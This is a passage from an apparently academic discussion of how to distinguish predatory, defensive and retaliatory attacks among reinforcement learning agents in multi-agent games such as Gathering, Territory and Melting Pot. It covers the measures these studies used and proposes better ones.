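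A two-hit rule doesn't by itself guarantee that a victim can fire back. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-growing game, a player has to wait 4 steps between shots, but its first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, so it can land the second hit before the target can move. Without the freeze, the 4-step wait would give the victim time to turn and fire once.

If agents could always fire back after being hit, one that wanted only security could more safely wait to be hit before firing. A first shot would then be better evidence of predation, though not proof, because a defensive agent might still shoot first to avoid a hit that brings it closer to removal. Between 2021 and 2022, Territory's designers raised the number of hits needed to remove an agent from one to two, but they also made paint dry four times as fast and changed how they trained the agents. A difference in scores between the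 two versions therefore can't be attributed to the extra hit.

A Territory agent sees only one square behind it, so a neighbour with its back turned is unlikely to be about to fire. Shooting that neighbour probably isn't defence against an immediate attack, although a frightened agent might choose that moment to remove a future threat.

This evidence is useful only if the shooter can see which way its target is facing. Melting Pot draws each object with 8 by 8 pixels, enough to show an agent's front and back. In Gathering and the commons game, each square is only one pixel in the view, so a rival probably appears as a single red dot. An agent there may shoot a rival in the back without being able to tell that the rival was facing away.

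### Knowing who fired

Gathering has two agents, so a victim has only one possible attacker. In the commons game, a victim has eleven possible attackers that all look alike, so if it retaliates when it returns, it may hit an agent that has done nothing. An observer could easily mistake this for predation.

In Territory, players can tell one another apart by colour. A simpler game shows more clearly how agents use this kind of information. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. In each episode, an agent played one round, in which it saw only its opponent's identity number and chose either hawk (attack) or dove (yield).

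The payoffs were R = 0, T = 5, S = −2 and P = −10, so greed (T − R) was 5 and fear (P − S) was −8. Against an opponent that attacked with probability p, playing hawk earned an agent 5 − 13p more on average than playing dove. An agent therefore did better to attack opponents that attacked less than about 38 per cent of the time, and to yield to the rest. Attacking an attacker always lowered an agent's payoff, so none of the attacks could be defensive in the sense used here.

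Pairs of agents settled into stable relationships in which one nearly always attacked and the other nearly always yielded. Together these relationships formed a pecking order, but which agent ranked highest varied from group to group. The 300 groups produced 248 different orders. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

The researchers then replaced the opponent's number with a random one in some or all episodes. The more accurately agents could identify their opponents, the stronger the pecking order became. The payoffs stayed the same, so recognition helped cause the pattern of attacks.

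In such a group, an agent's average attack rate is misleading. Suppose an agent always attacks three of its five opponents and never attacks the other two. Its average is 60 per cent, which suggests moderate aggression toward everyone, but it doesn't treat any opponent that way.

Rachum and colleagues say the dominant agents' attacks enforce the pecking order, because a subordinate that attacks a dominant agent usually ends up with −10. The effect resembles punishment, but the agents had no record of earlier rounds, so a dominant agent would attack a subordinate with a given number whether or not that subordinate had just rebelled.

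A further experiment shows that such habits can be far from retaliation. The researchers moved some trained agents into groups with untrained ones, which took the remaining identity numbers. With two trained agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched those in the original group in a median of 80 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A trained agent that kept attacking the same numbers would now be attacking newcomers that had never done anything to it.

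Agents in Territory probably don't form lasting habits of this kind around colours. Agapiou and colleagues moved each agent to a different player position between training episodes, so a colour presumably belonged to a different agent each time. An agent could still remember the colour of an attacker from earlier in the same episode. Territory is therefore a better place to look for targeted retaliation than a game in which identities stay fixed throughout training.

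Agents may also recognise each other without using the information. In the 2021 version of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players had distinct colours, but some scenarios included background agents that cooperated until a partner had defected on them (once in one scenario, twice in another) and then tried to defect against everyone. The defections spread until all these agents were defecting, even against partners that had never defected on them.

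To test whether an agent retaliates against its attacker in particular, researchers could swap the colours of two neighbours shortly after one of them attacks it. If the victim then fires at the neighbour that now has the attacker's colour, it is using colour to choose its target. If it fires at whichever neighbour is closer, the shot is poor evidence of targeted retaliation.

### What the standard measures leave out

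The beam-use rate that Leibo and colleagues used in Gathering divides an agent's shots by the steps with both agents in play. The commons-game researchers used a peace measure instead:

P = (NT − Σᵢ Oᵢ) / T,

where N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in the episode, and Oᵢ is the number of steps that agent i spends out of the game. They averaged the result over episodes. P is the average number of agents in play, so it equals N if nobody removes anyone.

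The beam-use rate includes shots that miss, while the peace measure (P) changes only when an agent leaves the game. Neither records the target or what happened before the shot. In the commons game, 120 tags in an episode would give a P of 9 whether one agent made them all or each of the twelve agents made ten.

Both measures can also change with the removal time when firing stays the same. If two agents make 20 removals between them in 1,000 steps, P is 1.8 with a removal time of 10 steps and 1.5 with a removal time of 25. The beam-use rate may have a similar but smaller problem if it counts shots fired while the rival was away. An agent that fires at random on 1 per cent of steps would then have a rate of 0.01 if its rival is always present and 0.0125 if the rival is away for a fifth of the time.

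Two invented logs show how much these scores can leave out. In both, Red and Blue share an apple patch for 100 steps, and two hits remove an agent for 25 steps.

| Steps | Red raids Blue | Red answers Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Both pick apples on their own sides | Both pick apples on their own sides |
| 20 | Red hits Blue | Blue hits Red |
| 21 | Red hits Blue again and removes it | Red turns to face Blue |
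| 22 | Red moves to Blue's side | Red hits Blue |
| 23 | Red picks Blue's apples | Red hits Blue again and removes it |
| 24–46 | Red picks Blue's apples | Red picks apples on its own side |
| 47–49 | Blue returns and hits Red once | Blue returns at step 49 |
| 50–100 | Both pick apples | Both pick apples |

In both logs, Red fires twice, Blue fires once, and Blue is away for 25 steps, which leaves 75 steps with both agents in play. Red's beam-use rate is 2/75, or about 0.027, and Blue's is about 0.013. P is 1.75. The scores are identical, but Red starts the fight in one log and responds to an attack in the other.

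### Records that would reveal more

We could tell these logs apart if they also recorded who fired first, how recently the shooter had been hit, whose resource was at stake, and who took it afterwards. Akkil and colleagues could follow the order of attacks in *Emergence World*, but the other three measures are proposals that the studies described here did not use. Melting Pot's software could supply much of this information, because the events it registers can depend on which players were involved and where they were.

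Who shot first is a useful measure mainly when victims can shoot back. Researchers would also need to decide when one fight ends and another begins. If Blue waits 200 steps before shooting back, and researchers count a new fight after 100 steps without a shot, they will record Blue as the aggressor.

Time since the last hit can show whether an agent retaliates, but only if the baseline accounts for where rivals are standing. An agent that has just been hit probably has an armed rival nearby and lined up with it, and may fire for that reason alone. Suppose an agent fires on 12 per cent of steps in the ten-step window after a hit, and on 3 per cent of all other steps. If it also fires on 11 per cent of steps when a rival stands in a similar position but has not hit it, the hit itself has made little difference.

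Ownership is easy to record in Territory but not in Gathering, where apples belong to nobody. Researchers could, for example, assign each spot to the agent that has picked apples there most often in the last 50 steps, but this would sometimes make an invader the owner of land it had just taken.

Leaving the resource alone after an attack is stronger evidence of motive than taking it. An agent that repeatedly removes a neighbour but never touches its apples or walls is unlikely to be attacking for immediate gain. If the agent does take them, gain is a possible motive but not a certain one, since an agent that fired in self-defence also has no reason to leave free apples behind.

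Researchers should keep all of these records separately for each pair of agents. Rachum and colleagues did this for attack rates and used the difference between the two agents' rates to identify dominance. That difference is zero both for two agents that never attack each other and for two that always do, so researchers also need to report both rates.

Researchers can't identify a pre-emptive shot from even a complete record, because there may be no earlier attack in it. Blue may have been about to fire when Red raided it. To test for pre-emption, researchers have to change how dangerous the opponent is and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

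### Features that separate or mix the motives

The table combines features of existing games with the proposals above.

| Feature | Separates the motives | Mixes the motives |
|---|---|---|
| Test opponent | Competes for the resource but never fires | Owns nothing worth taking, or became aggressive beside agents rewarded for attacking |
| Training partners | Include some that are recognisably harmless | Can all attack |
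| Hits needed for removal | Two or more, with time to reply between them | One, or two if the first freezes the victim |
| Beam range | Shorter than the agent's view | As long as the agent's view |
| View of a rival | Shows which way it faces, with memory of how it has behaved | Shows a single dot, with no memory |
| Identity within an episode | Each agent looks different | All rivals look the same |
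| Identity across training | Colours change owners between episodes | Fixed labels let agents form habits toward particular rivals |
| Ownership | The game marks who holds each resource | Observers have to guess from who picked there |
| Measure of attack | Ordered events for each pair of agents | Total shots or removals |
| Shots after a hit | Compared with shots from similar positions without a hit | Compared with all other steps |
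| Victim's resource after an attack | The attacker leaves it alone | The attacker takes it |
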